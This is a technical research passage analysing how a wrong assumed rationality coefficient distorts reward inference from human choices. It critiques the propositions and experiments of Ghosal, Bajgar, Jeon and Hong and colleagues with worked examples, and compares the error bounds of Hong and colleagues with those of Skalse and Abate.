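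Two features are enough to show the problem. Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.8), which have length 1, and the learner considers only weights of that length. In 80% of comparisons, the options differ only by one unit of the first feature. In the other 20%, they differ only by one unit of the second. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives the following weights. In the last two rows, the true weights are swapped to (0.8, 0.6).

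| True weights | β* | β̂ | Inferred weights | Ranking of the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 | (0.93, 0.38) | reversed |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | (0.13, 0.99) | correct, but exaggerated |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 1 | (0.94, 0.33) | correct, but exaggerated |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 5 | (0.17, 0.98) | reversed |

In the first row, the person's choices reflect the product of β* and the weights, which is (3, 4). The learner can only consider products of length 1, so it has to predict too many errors for both features. It gets the best overall fit by giving most of that length to the first feature, because this reduces the mismatch where it occurs most often.

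In the second row, the true product is (0.6, 0.8), but the learner must choose a product of length 5, so it now has to predict too few errors somewhere. This worsens the fit least in rare comparisons, so the learner adds the extra length to the second feature. The first feature's product is 0.64, close to its true value of 0.6.

Underestimating rationality exaggerates the weights of features that are often tested in the data, while overestimating it exaggerates the weights of those rarely tested. Either error can reverse the ranking of two features, depending on which one the person values more. As data accumulate, the posterior also concentrates entirely on the wrong weights, whether β̂ is too high or too low.

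If the learner could choose a weight vector of any length, it would infer (3, 4) in the first row and (0.12, 0.16) in the second, and both point in the right direction.

Fixing either the length of the weights or β̂ is enough to set the scale of the reward, and fixing both will usually set two conflicting scales. In the first row, a learner that kept the weights at length 1 and fitted β̂ along with them would find β̂ = 5 and the correct weights. A learner that already knows the length of the true weights doesn't need the calibration that Kaufmann and colleagues consider necessary. It then finds the coefficient per unit of that length.

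An upper limit on rewards matters only when β̂ is too low. In the earlier example, the learner accepts only rewards between 0 and 1, and A, B and C are truly worth 0, 0.5 and 1. If β* = 5 and β̂ = 1, the best-fitting rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so the learner infers that A and B are equally good even though the person picks B twelve times as often as A. With these rewards, the learner predicts that the person will pick A and B 21% of the time each, while the true figures are 0.6% and 7.5%. Lower rewards for A and B would fit the choices better, but the learner can't go below 0.

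### Testing the case for underestimation

Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring toward a low β when no accurate estimate is available. In their simulations, underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it, and they offer three propositions to explain why.

#### Proposition 1: a low β̂ is harmless if the person is perfect

According to Proposition 1, if the person always chooses the best option, the true reward r* is a maximum likelihood estimate for every β̂ ≥ 0, so no candidate reward makes the choices more probable. The proof starts from the fact that the chosen option c has the highest reward under r*. It then treats r* as a maximiser of exp(β̂ · r(c)), and treats that as equivalent to maximising the probability of the choice.

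Neither step is valid. Other reward functions can give c a higher reward than r* does, even though c is the best option under r*. The probability of the choice is exp(β̂ · r(c)) divided by a sum over all the options, and the proof cannot drop this sum because it depends on the reward function.

The proposition itself is also false. If the person picks the best option and at least one other option is worse, doubling every reward makes the choice more probable at any positive β̂. So r* is not a maximum likelihood estimate if the learner also considers 2r*. Fixing the length of the weight vector rules out doubling, but the proposition is still false. With true weights of (0.6, 0.8), a perfectly rational person prefers one unit of the second feature to one unit of the first. At β̂ = 1, the true weights give this choice a probability of 55%, while the weights (0, 1) give it 73%. The proposition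 holds only at β̂ = 0, where every reward function fits equally well. In the limit of infinite β̂, the true reward again ties for the highest likelihood if each choice was the only best option.

Ghosal and colleagues use the proposition to argue that a low β̂ remains a good choice even for an optimal person. But a low β̂ can reverse the ranking of features, as a slightly larger example shows. The true weights are again (0.6, 0.8), and the learner again considers only weights of length 1. Of the comparisons, 70% test only the first feature, 20% test only the second, and 10% offer one unit of the first against one unit of the second. The person never makes a mistake, so they choose the second feature in every direct comparison between the two. With β̂ = 1 and unlimited data, the learner infers weights of about (0.79, 0.61), which rank the first feature above the second, contrary to every direct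 comparison. The learner ranks the features correctly only if β̂ is above about 1.96.

The low β̂ makes the learner treat those direct comparisons as possible mistakes, while the many comparisons that test only the first feature keep increasing that feature's weight. The more frequent comparisons therefore outweigh the direct ones, even though the direct ones are more informative.

#### Proposition 2: a higher β̂ means more confidence

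Proposition 2 says that the learner becomes more confident, or overconfident, as β̂ increases. The argument covers the two extremes. At β̂ = 0 every reward function makes the choice equally probable, so with a uniform prior the entropy is as high as it can be. As β̂ goes to infinity, the posterior drops every reward function under which a better option was available. (If the choice tied with others for best, the probability is divided among them.)

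Confidence need not grow steadily in between, as the route example shows. After the 20 mornings, the learner is undecided at β̂ = 0, 85% sure at β̂ = 0.55 that the person likes scenery, undecided again at β̂ = 1.22, and nearly certain at β̂ = 2 that the person is indifferent. If β* is 1.22, the ideal learner is undecided, and a learner that underestimates β* as 0.55 is overconfident. That learner is risk-seeking by Jonnavittula and Losey's definition, although underestimation is supposed to make it risk-averse.

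A high β̂ can also leave the learner with almost no confidence. If a learner thinks A is equally likely to be better than B by 1 or by 2, and then sees the person choose A, its belief in the larger gap is 50% at β̂ = 0, 54.6% at β̂ = 1 and 50.2% at β̂ = 5. A person who practically never errs would choose A in either case, so the learner can infer almost nothing from the choice about the size of the gap.

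Jonnavittula and Losey prove a similar proposition about choice sets, the sets of options people actually have. Their argument works because they assume people are perfectly rational, so each choice has a probability of either 1 or 0 under any given reward function. If the learner adds options that the person didn't have, this can rule out more reward functions but never bring one back, so under a uniform prior the learner's confidence can only increase. The same reasoning doesn't apply to β̂, because changing it raises some probabilities and lowers others.

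In their main example, a person uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry coffee, and the best they can manage is to spill three quarters of it. If the robot assumes that they could have kept the cup upright, then for any positive β̂ it favours the hypothesis that they wanted to spill the coffee. Lowering β̂ makes the robot less sure of this but doesn't change which hypothesis it favours.

#### Proposition 3: mistakes count against the true reward

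According to Proposition 3, if the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward decreases exponentially as β̂ increases. The proof establishes this only for an upper bound on the likelihood. If the chosen option is worth Δ less than the best one, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β̂Δ). The probability itself may rise before it falls, as it does for the pleasant route.

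A fall in the true reward function's likelihood need not harm the learner, because the likelihoods of other reward functions may fall faster. In the six-to-four example, the four choices of B count against the hypothesis that A is better, but the six choices of A count more heavily against the hypothesis that B is better. The true reward function loses to another candidate only if the mistakes are less serious under that candidate.

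Indifference is often such a candidate. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and the person picks A nine times out of ten, as we would expect at β* = 2.2. The learner initially considers it equally likely that A is better by 1 and that the person is indifferent. With β̂ = 2.2, it ends up 98% sure that A is better. With β̂ = 10, it is only 4% sure, because a nearly perfect chooser would so rarely pick B even once that random choice explains the data better. The learner starts to favor indifference when β̂ exceeds about 6.9.

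Underestimating β does less harm in this case. With β̂ = 1, the learner assigns 94% probability to A being better. Lower values move that probability toward 50% but never make indifference the more probable hypothesis.

#### What survives of the advice

A low β̂ limits how much any one choice can mislead the learner. If two options differ in reward by at most G under every candidate reward, a single comparison can multiply the odds between two candidates by at most exp(β̂G). For G = 1, this factor is 1.2 at β̂ = 0.2 and 148 at β̂ = 5. There is therefore good reason to use a low value when the learner sees only a few choices and some of them are mistakes. However, the learner then needs more choices to reach the same confidence and depends more on its prior in the meantime.

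A very low β̂ may also do less damage to behaviour than to the inferred reward itself. Suppose the prior is uniform over weight vectors of length 1 with four features, as in Ghosal and colleagues' gridworlds, and the learner sees a few comparisons. For small β̂, the average weight vector under the posterior is approximately

(β̂/4) · Σ [features of the chosen option − average features of the two options].

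As β̂ approaches 0, the vector of average reward weights shrinks towards zero but keeps its direction. It moves further from the true weights, but a machine that optimises the average reward behaves the same way because only the vector's direction affects its choices. Underestimating the coefficient can therefore increase the error in the weights without increasing regret.

The direction may still be wrong, because the sum counts each feature as often as it is tested in the data. This bias towards frequently tested features also reversed the ranking in the first row of the table of weights, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. The advice to underestimate is therefore strongest for small samples. This is consistent with simulations by Bajgar and colleagues, in which deliberate underestimation did best with few demonstrations but the pattern changed with more.

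A designer who can't estimate β* is safer letting the size of the reward vary than fixing it and choosing a low β̂. When the size can vary, choosing β̂ amounts to choosing how strongly the prior pulls the rewards together, and that pull weakens as data accumulate.

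## Experiments that vary the assumed coefficient

In a simulation, the experimenter can make people exactly Boltzmann-rational and give the learner a wrong β̂ while the rest of its model is correct. Ghosal and colleagues seem to have run the first systematic test of this kind. They found that overestimating rationality does more harm than underestimating it, but their choice of rewards and measures probably accounts for part of the difference. (As before, the worked examples are original calculations, not results from the papers.)

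### Five responses in a gridworld

The task is to cross a 10 by 10 grid of coloured tiles to a goal in the bottom right corner, and the environment adds 10% noise to the moves. The learner receives five responses of one type (demonstrations, comparisons of two paths, or emergency stops) and computes the exact posterior over its 1,000 candidate rewards. For an emergency stop, the person sees the robot's planned path and chooses the step at which to end it.

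Ghosal and colleagues compare three learners. Default assumes β̂ = 1, Oracle uses β* itself, and Fitted uses an estimate of β* made beforehand from the person's responses under known rewards. Each learner optimises the posterior mean reward, and its normalised regret is 0 if the resulting behaviour is as good as possible and 1 if it is no better than a random policy.

When the simulated people err a lot, Default has much higher regret than Fitted, whose curve covers Oracle's. When the people are more careful than Default assumes, Default's regret stays close to that of the other two.

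Default goes wrong with noisy people because, at this reward scale, β̂ = 1 assumes that people make few mistakes. If one path spends ten more steps than another on a colour worth 0.5 more per step, their total rewards differ by 5. A person with β* = 0.1 picks the worse path 38% of the time, whereas β̂ = 1 implies that mistake only once in 150 comparisons.

Oracle's advantage over Default is expected. If a learner's prior matches the way the experimenter draws the rewards, and the learner optimises its average reward, no other β̂ can give lower average regret than the true one. Normalising the regret weakens this guarantee slightly. The experiment is useful for showing how large the loss is and which error is worse.

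Fitted also receives more data than Default, because it gets 20 calibration responses (five for each of four known rewards) on top of the five it learns from. The mean error of the fitted coefficient is 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops. The figure for comparisons is surprisingly low, since 20 comparisons leave a standard error of about a third of β* even with ideally chosen pairs. Either the coefficients were small or positive and negative errors partly cancelled. If errors of about a third occurred, they evidently did little harm, because Fitted still matched Oracle.

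The design also makes underestimating rationality look somewhat safer than it is, because β̂ stays at 1 while β* varies. Default underestimates rationality only when the person is careful and so gives answers that are easy to learn from, and it overestimates rationality only when the answers are poor. A fairer test would give the same answers to a learner that underestimates rationality and one that overestimates it.

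Ghosal and colleagues also built a driving simulator with a three-lane road, but they tested it only with systematically biased feedback, so the results provide no evidence about people who make only random errors.

### Worse rewards without worse behaviour

When Default underestimates the coefficient, the squared distance between its inferred rewards and the true rewards is larger than for Fitted and Oracle, even though its regret is about the same. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to constant shifts, which can change every reward without changing behaviour. That explanation is doubtful here because the episode ends at the goal, so adding a constant to every tile's reward changes how attractive long paths are compared with short ones.

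A more likely cause is that a low β̂ shrinks the average weights towards zero, as the previous section explained. Suppose a person with β* = 1 has true weights of (0.8, 0.6) on two features, and the learner's prior is uniform over all weight vectors of length 1. In four comparisons, the person chooses between one unit more and one unit less of the first feature, and picks the better option three times. In a fifth, the person makes the same kind of choice about the second feature and picks the better option.

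| β̂ | Average weights under the posterior | Squared error | Regret when choosing between one unit of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.05, 0.025) | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.40, 0.24) | 0.29 | 0 |
| 10 | (0.16, 0.98) | 0.56 | 0.2 |

The lowest β̂ gives the largest error, but the learner still ranks the features correctly. With β̂ = 10, the one mistake counts heavily against any large weight on the first feature. Because the weights must have a total length of 1, the learner moves almost all the weight to the second feature, which it has seen tested only once. The gridworlds show the same pattern, where underestimation raises the squared error and overestimation raises both the squared error and the regret.

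Underestimating the coefficient produces a squared error of at most about 1, because the average weights stay near zero and the true vector has length 1. A confident learner can do worse, with a squared error of 2 if its weights are at right angles to the true ones and 4 if they are the exact opposite.

### A missing division by β

Fixing the length of the reward vector already prevents the learners in these gridworlds from compensating for a wrong β̂. The model of demonstrations may contain a second obstacle. Ghosal and colleagues print the soft value function as

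V_soft(s) = E[Q_soft(s, a) − log π(a | s)],

where the average is over the person's actions. In the causal entropy model, the logarithm should be divided by β, as it is in the corresponding formula of Villin and colleagues. The two versions agree only at β = 1.

To see whether the printed version keeps the rescaling identity, multiply the soft action value by β:

β · Q_soft(s, a) = β · r(s, a) + γ · E[β · Q_soft(s′, a′) + β · H(s′)].

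Here H(s′) is the entropy of the person's choice in the next state. With the division, H(s′) would not be multiplied by β, and β and the reward would appear only as a product. In the printed version, H(s′) is still multiplied by β, so halving β and doubling the reward changes behaviour whenever one action leads to more varied later choices than another.

The difference can be large, as in the corridor from the first section, which has one prize worth 1 on the right and a choice of ten prizes worth 0.9 each on the left.

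| β | Goes left, with the division | Goes left, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 99.998% |
| 50 | 6.3% | practically always |

Under the printed formula, a higher β makes the person take the worse door more reliably, so β no longer measures rationality. If the person follows this formula with β* = 5 and the learner assumes β̂ = 1, the learner concludes that each left prize is worth 8.7 more than the right one, when it is worth 0.1 less. The error remains even with unlimited data and no limit on the size of the rewards.

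This may be only a misprint, and the program may use the correct formula. Either way, the error can't explain the whole result, because Ghosal and colleagues report that a fitted coefficient also helps with comparisons and emergency stops, which don't use the soft value function.

### Crossing the true and assumed coefficients

Bajgar and colleagues avoid the problem of comparing careful people with careless ones. They chose four values of β that produce distinct behaviour in gridworlds, from random to optimal, and paired each demonstrator value with each learner value. They ran the 16 combinations with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. The learner is QVIRL, their program for approximating the posterior over optimal action values.

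With little data, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. With more data, the choice of coefficient explained more of the variation in the results. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that slightly underestimating the coefficient is safer than overestimating it.

Their measure is not regret, however. They compare how much probability the demonstrator and the learner put on the truly optimal action in situations held out from training. For two actions, QVIRL's approximate probability for the action it considers better is

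1 / (1 + exp(−β̂m / √(1 + 3β̂²s²/π²))),

where m is the expected difference in value between the actions and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Multiplying every value by 10 multiplies both m and s by 10, and dividing β̂ by 10 cancels this exactly. The measure is therefore blind to rescaling that compensates for a wrong β̂.

The error measure does change when values are rescaled and β̂ does not offset the rescaling. Suppose QVIRL has no uncertainty about its values (so s is 0), and the product of coefficient and value gap is 2 for the demonstrator but only 1 for QVIRL. The demonstrator takes the better action 88.1% of the time, while QVIRL predicts 73.1%. The measure counts this as an error of 15 percentage points, although a machine that always took the action QVIRL rates higher would lose nothing.

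Whether the measure uses probabilities or their logarithms also matters. Bajgar and colleagues refer to probabilities in the text but to log probabilities in the figure caption. Suppose a learner infers a gap of 1 between two actions in every state, is certain of it, and ranks the actions correctly in 70% of states.

| β̂ | Average probability of the better action | Average log probability | States where its preferred action is best |
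|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.9% | −0.62 | 70% |
| 1 | 59.2% | −0.61 | 70% |
| 5 | 69.7% | −1.51 | 70% |

The highest β̂ scores best on probability and worst on log probability, although the learner makes the same decisions in all three rows. Confident mistakes lower log probability sharply, and a learner with one demonstration will make many mistakes. If the figure shows log probabilities, the advantage of underestimating the coefficient in small samples could arise without any difference in behaviour.

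The measured difference can also be negative. This happens when a learner watches a nearly random demonstrator, works out the optimal actions, and puts more probability on them than the demonstrator does. In that case, it isn't obvious that a value closer to zero would be better.

Fifteen demonstrations are also a small sample. In the paper's main gridworld experiments, the grid has 64 squares and each demonstration has at most 5 steps. At that length, 15 demonstrations provide at most 75 choices, little more than one per square. We can't tell from the results whether the effect of β̂ would disappear with unlimited data, as the rescaling identity implies it would for a learner that can change the scale.

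### When matching the true coefficient is not best

An earlier simulation by Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between feedback types instead. If a person could have corrected a robot but switched it off, that choice is also evidence about the reward. They gave the choice of feedback type its own rationality coefficient, set its true value to 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5, varied the assumed value from 0 to 10, and averaged the results over 50 random reward functions.

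Assuming the wrong coefficient mattered most when the true coefficient was 0, because the person's choice of feedback type then carries no information. A learner that treats the choice as informative changes its beliefs for no reason. At the higher true values, a wrong coefficient changed the learner's beliefs very little.

After seeing one choice between two options whose rewards differ by 1, an observer should be 50% confident that the chosen option is better if the person's rationality coefficient is 0, 92.4% confident if it is 2.5 and 99.3% confident if it is 5. Assuming 5 when the true coefficient is 0 therefore changes the observer's belief far more than assuming 2.5 when it is 5.

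More surprisingly, the true coefficient did not always give the lowest expected regret. Jeon and colleagues explain that the true coefficient also determines how often the person gives each type of feedback. Another explanation is that the robot benefits from overconfidence under their definition of regret, which averages over the behaviours that are optimal for each reward function in the posterior, as if the robot drew one of these functions at random and acted on it.

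Suppose option A or option B is better by 1, each with equal probability, and a person with β* = 1 makes one choice.

| β̂ | Regret if the robot draws a reward at random | Regret if it optimises the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The person is right 73.1% of the time, so the best policy is always to follow their choice. A robot with β̂ = 5 almost always follows it, even when the robot draws a reward at random. With β̂ = 1, the robot goes against the person's choice more than a quarter of the time and loses more reward than it gains by doing so. Under this definition of regret, overestimating rationality can be an advantage. The robots in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment optimise the average reward, so they don't get this benefit.

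### Noisier answers and rescaled values

Some recent studies vary a coefficient without isolating the effect of a wrong one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that uses comparisons to correct a faulty reward function. In one gridworld, raising the temperature of the simulated answers (1/β*) from 1 to 1.1 has no effect on performance, but raising it to 2 lowers performance.

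Doubling the temperature makes the answers less accurate. According to the paper, a pair that people label correctly 90% of the time at temperature 1 gets the correct label only 75% of the time at temperature 2. For a majority vote to be wrong less than 3% of the time, we need 3 answers per pair at temperature 1 and 13 at temperature 2. Even a learner that knew the temperature would face the same loss of information. To isolate the harm from the wrong assumption, the experiment would need a second learner that receives the same noisy answers but assumes the right coefficient.

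Jonnavittula and Losey also simulate people at several levels of rationality, but they deliberately give the robot a wrong assumption about which options people have.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) varies only the assumed coefficient, β̂. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer values from the actions of language-model agents, and compares these actions with beliefs decoded from the agents before and after they reason. Changing β̂ alters the scale of the inferred values and the sharpness of the predicted choices, but the gap between beliefs and actions shrinks after reasoning at every setting tested. We would expect this if rescaling absorbs most of the error, since the conclusion depends on the direction of a change. But nobody knows the agents' true β* or whether they choose by the Boltzmann rule. The fitted models predict only 29.2% of held-out actions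 before reasoning and 45.2% after it.

### Where the asymmetry comes from

Underestimating β seems safe in large part because the samples are small. With only five responses, a low β̂ limits the damage that one mistake can do. A low β̂ also keeps the learner close to its prior, which does no harm if the experimenter draws the true rewards from that same prior, as Bajgar and colleagues do in their main gridworld experiments. A designer working with a real person has to guess the prior, and staying close to a wrong guess can do harm.

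Fixing the length of the reward vector can make either overestimating or underestimating β harmful, but underestimating it is harmful mainly when some features appear in the data much more often than others. If the four tile colours appear about equally often, even a very low β̂ largely preserves their ranking.

For example, let the true weights be (0.6, 0.8) with β* = 5, and let half of the comparisons test each feature. With unlimited data and β̂ close to 0, a learner restricted to weights of length 1 infers about (0.68, 0.73). It ranks the features correctly but makes the difference between their weights much too small. In the earlier example, where 80% of the comparisons tested the first feature, β̂ = 1 was enough to reverse the order. A gridworld with one very common colour would therefore be a harder test of the advice to underestimate β*.

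Neither Ghosal and colleagues nor Bajgar and colleagues compare a learner that can rescale the reward with one that can't, on the same answers and at increasing sample sizes. Theory predicts that the two learners would start out similar and then diverge, with only the one that can rescale the reward recovering from a wrong β̂.

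## How far errors in a human model can carry into the reward

A wrong β̂ is only one way for a model of human choice to be wrong. No such model is perfect, so it would help to know whether a nearly correct model always leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it sometimes doesn't, and then give conditions under which it does. (They don't apply their results to β. Those calculations are original, as are the other worked examples.)

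### Two measures of error

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖². They do not measure lost performance, because inferred rewards are often meant for use in new environments, and there is always some environment where a small error in the reward causes a large loss.

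For the error in the human model they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p*(a) · log [p*(a) / p̂(a)],

where p*(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, p̂(a) is the model's prediction, and the sum runs over all actions. D is 0 if the model is exactly right. If a person picks the better of two options 73.1% of the time and the model predicts 62.2%, D is 0.026. If the model predicts 99.995%, D is 2.1, because the person keeps doing something the model considers almost impossible.

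### A tiny error in the model and a huge one in the reward

Theorem 2 concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a wheel by some angle. For any model and any finite set of demonstrations, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every reward. The learner still gets this person's reward badly wrong. The demonstrations aren't flukes in the usual sense, since each demonstrated action must be the person's most likely one.

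In one example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ). Low numbers give the highest reward when θ is near 0, and high numbers do when θ is near 1. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β̂ = 1. This model is correct except that a person with θ below 0.001 is a billion times more likely than it predicts to pick a number inside one tiny window.

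Suppose the window is centred on 0.99 and is a trillionth wide. A person with θ near 0 then picks a number inside it about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence is only 0.012. But if the learner sees the single choice 0.99, it infers that θ is close to 1, at the wrong end of the range. (Hong and colleagues centre the window on exactly 1. The reward there is 0 for every θ below 1, so the learner would infer 0.5 instead.)

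In the printed theorem, the squared error is above half of its largest possible value. The proof supports only a quarter, because a learner that infers the middle of a range is never off by more than half the range, and half squared is a quarter.

Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, since the person has to be biased at exactly the actions that ended up in the data. Although 0.99 is the most likely single number, 9,994 choices in 10,000 fall outside the window, so a larger sample would correct the mistake. The construction also fails when there are few options, because we can't then make one action much more probable without visibly changing how the person behaves.

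### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Theorem 3 excludes these cases by assuming strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c above 0. Under this assumption,

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is now an average over the states the person visits, calculated at the true reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward.

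The last step of the printed proof is loose, because it treats as a divergence an average that isn't one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound:

1. The inferred parameters θ̂ maximise the average log probability of the person's choices under the model. Because the curve bends, moving from θ̂ to θ* lowers this average by at least (c/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖².
2. The drop equals the model's divergence from the person at θ* minus its divergence at θ̂.
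3. A divergence is never negative, so the drop is at most the divergence at θ*. Multiplying by 2/c gives the theorem.

Limited data also causes sampling error. Hong and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the correct model would infer exactly θ* from the same demonstrations.

Hong and colleagues motivate the assumption with the example of someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding will never make that person switch to vanilla. They also give a counterexample, a small grid in which going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the person go up is therefore evidence for both low and high values of θ, and the likelihood curve dips in the middle. The same thing can happen whenever an action keeps several later options open, which is common in sequential tasks.

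### Simulated biases and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested whether the reward error stays small in more natural cases. Their gridworlds are 8 by 4 squares and contain lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. The agent moves in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner is given everything except the goal's value, for which there are 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It receives the person's exact visiting frequencies instead of a sample.

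One group of simulated people underestimated the chance of an unintended move, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was safer. Another group discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. In both cases, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did, because the same bias changed behaviour more on some maps than on others.

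The second task was the Lunar Lander game. The unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad, and each dataset had 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the lander, and others had not finished learning the game. Reward errors were again small when the divergences were small.

For the last test, Hong and colleagues collected flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's model mixed a near-optimal policy with this human policy. As the share of the human policy rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell.

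The reward error had to reach zero at the end of that process, because the model was then identical to the policy that produced the data, but its steady decline before that point is a useful finding. However, every experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, which limits the ways the inferred reward can be wrong, and merging 10 people into one policy removes the differences between them. None of the experiments varied β̂.

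The theory gives much weaker assurance than the experiments do. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, by

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̂ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*)].

With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. A model with a divergence of 500 would give the person's ordinary behaviour almost zero probability, so the bound guarantees nothing here.

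### The bound applied to β

For a softmax over fixed action values, the divergence caused by a wrong β̂ has a simple form. If β̂ is close to β*,

D ≈ ½ · (β̂ − β*)² · Var(Q),

where Var(Q) is the variance of the action values over the person's own choices. This follows from the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula's denominator. As a function of β, its slope is the average value of the chosen action and its curvature is the variance. D is the height of this curve at β̂ above the tangent drawn at β*.

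For three actions worth 0, 1 and 2 and a person with β* = 1, the variance is 0.42. With β̂ = 1.2, the formula gives a divergence of 0.0085, and the exact figure is 0.0080. Halving the error in β̂ divides the divergence by about four, so a small error changes the predicted behaviour very little. The formula doesn't apply directly to the causal entropy model in sequential tasks, where the action values depend on β.

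Theorem 3 also requires the curvature c. In a comparison of two options, the log probability of a choice has curvature β̂² · p̂(1 − p̂) in the reward gap, where p̂ is the predicted probability of choosing the better option. This is at most β̂²/4, so c shrinks at least as fast as β̂². The same divergence therefore allows a much larger reward error at a low β̂ than at a moderate one.

The table below assumes unlimited data from a person with β* = 1 who compares two options with a true gap of 1. Here c is the smallest curvature between the true gap and the inferred gap, which is all the proof requires.

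| β̂ | Inferred gap | Squared error | Divergence D | Curvature c | Bound 2D/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 81 | 0.089 | 0.0020 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.049 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.1 | 0.0045 | 930 |

The bound is nearly exact when β̂ is too low, but more than a thousand times too large in the last row. The error is harmless in all four rows because the learner always ranks the options correctly. This also holds for longer reward vectors. With β* = 1 and β̂ = 0.1, the inferred rewards are ten times the true ones, so the squared error is (10 − 1)² = 81 times the squared length of the true reward vector, but the best policy stays the same.

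Squared distance also makes underestimating rationality look far worse than overestimating it. When overestimation shrinks the inferred reward, the squared error can't exceed the squared length of the true reward, but when underestimation inflates the inferred reward, the error has no upper limit. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret instead and found that overestimating rationality was worse.

Squared distance is more meaningful if something else fixes the unit of reward. In Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, the learner knows that the waypoint is worth 1, so it can't rescale all the rewards. Suppose the goal is worth 3, and a person with β* = 1 chooses between the waypoint and an attempt on the goal that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. The attempt is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is 0.8 more than the waypoint. A learner with β̂ = 10 infers an advantage of only 0.08, so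 it values the goal at 1.8 instead of 3. It still prefers the goal on this map. On a riskier map, where half of all attempts succeed, it values an attempt at 0.9 and chooses the waypoint, although an attempt is really worth 1.5.

### Small changes in behaviour that hide opposite preferences

Skalse and Abate object to squared distance because two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies the same way, as in the table, or be arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite ways. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition that nobody has shown to be plausible.

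Their own analysis uses the STARC distance, which ignores scale. They ask whether a model tolerates every small perturbation, meaning every person whose policy stays within some distance δ of the predicted one, whatever the reward. By their Theorem 2, the learner's error stays within ε for all such people if and only if the model is separating: reward functions more than ε apart must produce policies more than δ apart. (The theorem considers only people whose behaviour the model can reproduce with some reward.)

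Separation is necessary because two very different reward functions can produce almost the same policy. A person might follow the model perfectly except under these two rewards, where they behave under each as the model predicts for the other. Their behaviour is always close to the prediction, but if they have either of these rewards, the learner may infer the other.

Theorem 3 of the same paper shows that no continuous model is separating for any ε below 1, however small δ is. The Boltzmann and causal entropy models are both continuous, meaning that a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. Separation fails when people are nearly indifferent. With β = 1, someone who values A above B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone who values B above A by the same amount picks A 49.75% of the time. These preferences are opposites, at a STARC distance of 1, but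 the choice probabilities differ by only half a percentage point. Even with a perfect model, the learner would need more than 100,000 choices before the majority matched the person's preference 95% of the time.

Requiring every reward vector to have length 1 doesn't help. Rewards of 0.712 for A and 0.702 for B have a length of about 1, and so do the same rewards swapped. Nearly all of that length comes from the reward the two options share, which never affects a choice. Fixing the length after removing such undetectable parts would work better. For the Boltzmann model, some δ would then be small enough to be safe for any tolerance ε, though it might be very small.

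Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case with unlimited data, and that a less strict measure than STARC might allow more positive results. Their negative results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' positive ones because Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which implies that two rewards a distance d apart produce behaviour that diverges by at least c · d²/2. This is a kind of separation, expressed in squared distance. Skalse and Abate prove that continuous models lack the same property for STARC distance.

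The nearly indifferent person shows how both can be right. The squared distance between gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 is 0.0004, so Hong and colleagues would count mistaking one for the other as a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate count it as the largest error possible. Choosing the wrong option loses only 0.01 of reward, but no larger loss is possible in that choice. The squared distance is the better guide for a machine that makes the choice once, but if the machine makes it a million times, the loss adds up to 10,000.

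The two papers also reach different results for the discount factor because Hong and colleagues assume that the reward is unique. They give a bound proportional to the error, while Skalse and Abate prove that even the slightest error voids the guarantee. The uniqueness assumption rules out potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing any choice probability. In that direction the log probability is flat, so c is 0.

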